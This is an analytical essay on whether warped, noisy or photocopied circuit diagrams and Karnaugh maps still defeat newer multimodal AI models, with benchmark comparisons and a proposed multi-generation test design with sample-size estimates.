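On MMBench, the larger model's 2.5-point lead comes almost entirely from answering more questions correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro, its 6.6-point lead comes from gaining more from the image, though a larger drop when the image is altered offsets part of that gain. A smaller drop therefore explains little of either lead, but it accounts for nearly half of GPT-5's lead of about 9 points over GPT-4o on the altered images in the distraction benchmark.

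Models that guess better are little threat to a teacher who asks for the formula of an unfamiliar circuit, since the question text reveals almost nothing about the answer. General improvement is a threat, even if the relative drop in accuracy never shrinks. If a model solves 20% of clean diagrams and image damage cuts its accuracy by a quarter, it solves only 15% of the damaged ones. A successor that solves 96% of clean diagrams would solve 72% after the same relative drop.

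Some of this improvement doesn't require a better encoder. Lee and colleagues connected one encoder to four sizes of the Qwen3 language model and trained each connector in the same way. MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% with the 4B model to 45.3% with the 14B model, and was 43.4% with the 32B model, while accuracy without images stayed about the same. The larger language models evidently made better use of the same visual information. Repeating this experiment with damaged images would show whether larger models also lose less accuracy.

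### A test across generations

Nobody seems to have published a test of Gemini 3 or 4, GPT-5 or GPT-6, or a 2026 Claude model on warped or rotated circuit diagrams or Karnaugh maps. Pan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 noisy schematics, but no clean versions for comparison. GPT-5 lost only 1.3 points on Khaki and colleagues' simulated photographs, but these showed typeset text. The models in Burger and colleagues' experiment are at least one generation behind those of December 2026, and Gemini 2.5 is two behind. The experiment's 76% is therefore probably a low estimate of what a student could get today.

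Burger and colleagues suggest testing newer models to forecast how long the defence will last, and have made their materials public. Reusing their 110 items would make the new results comparable with the old ones. But newer models may have seen these items in training, so the test should also include new, similar diagrams and maps. Random lines should be kept away from the wires, or someone should check that each answer is still correct.

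Eighty diagrams are too few to detect a gradual change between model generations. If the drop in accuracy shrank from 20 points to 10 between two generations, and damaging the images rarely turned wrong answers right, detecting the change at the usual significance level and power would take roughly 230 diagrams. With 80, the change would have to be about 17 points to be detected. Testing as many maps as diagrams would allow a fair comparison of the two tasks.

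The test should run each model three times on four versions of every item (clean, warped, noisy and photocopied). For 230 diagrams and 230 maps, that is 5,520 runs per model, before adding different strengths or random patterns. It should include at least three generations of models from the same company, with the same image resolution and reasoning settings where possible. Older models may soon be unavailable, so it would be sensible to collect their answers first. A separate test with code tools switched on would be closer to what students use.

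Students should attempt the same damaged pictures without having seen the clean ones. If they solve 85% and the best model solves 76%, they lead by nine points on damaged pictures, however much the damage lowered the model's score. They would lose that lead if the next model reached 85%. Three model generations are too few to forecast reliably, so the test would need repeating with each major release.
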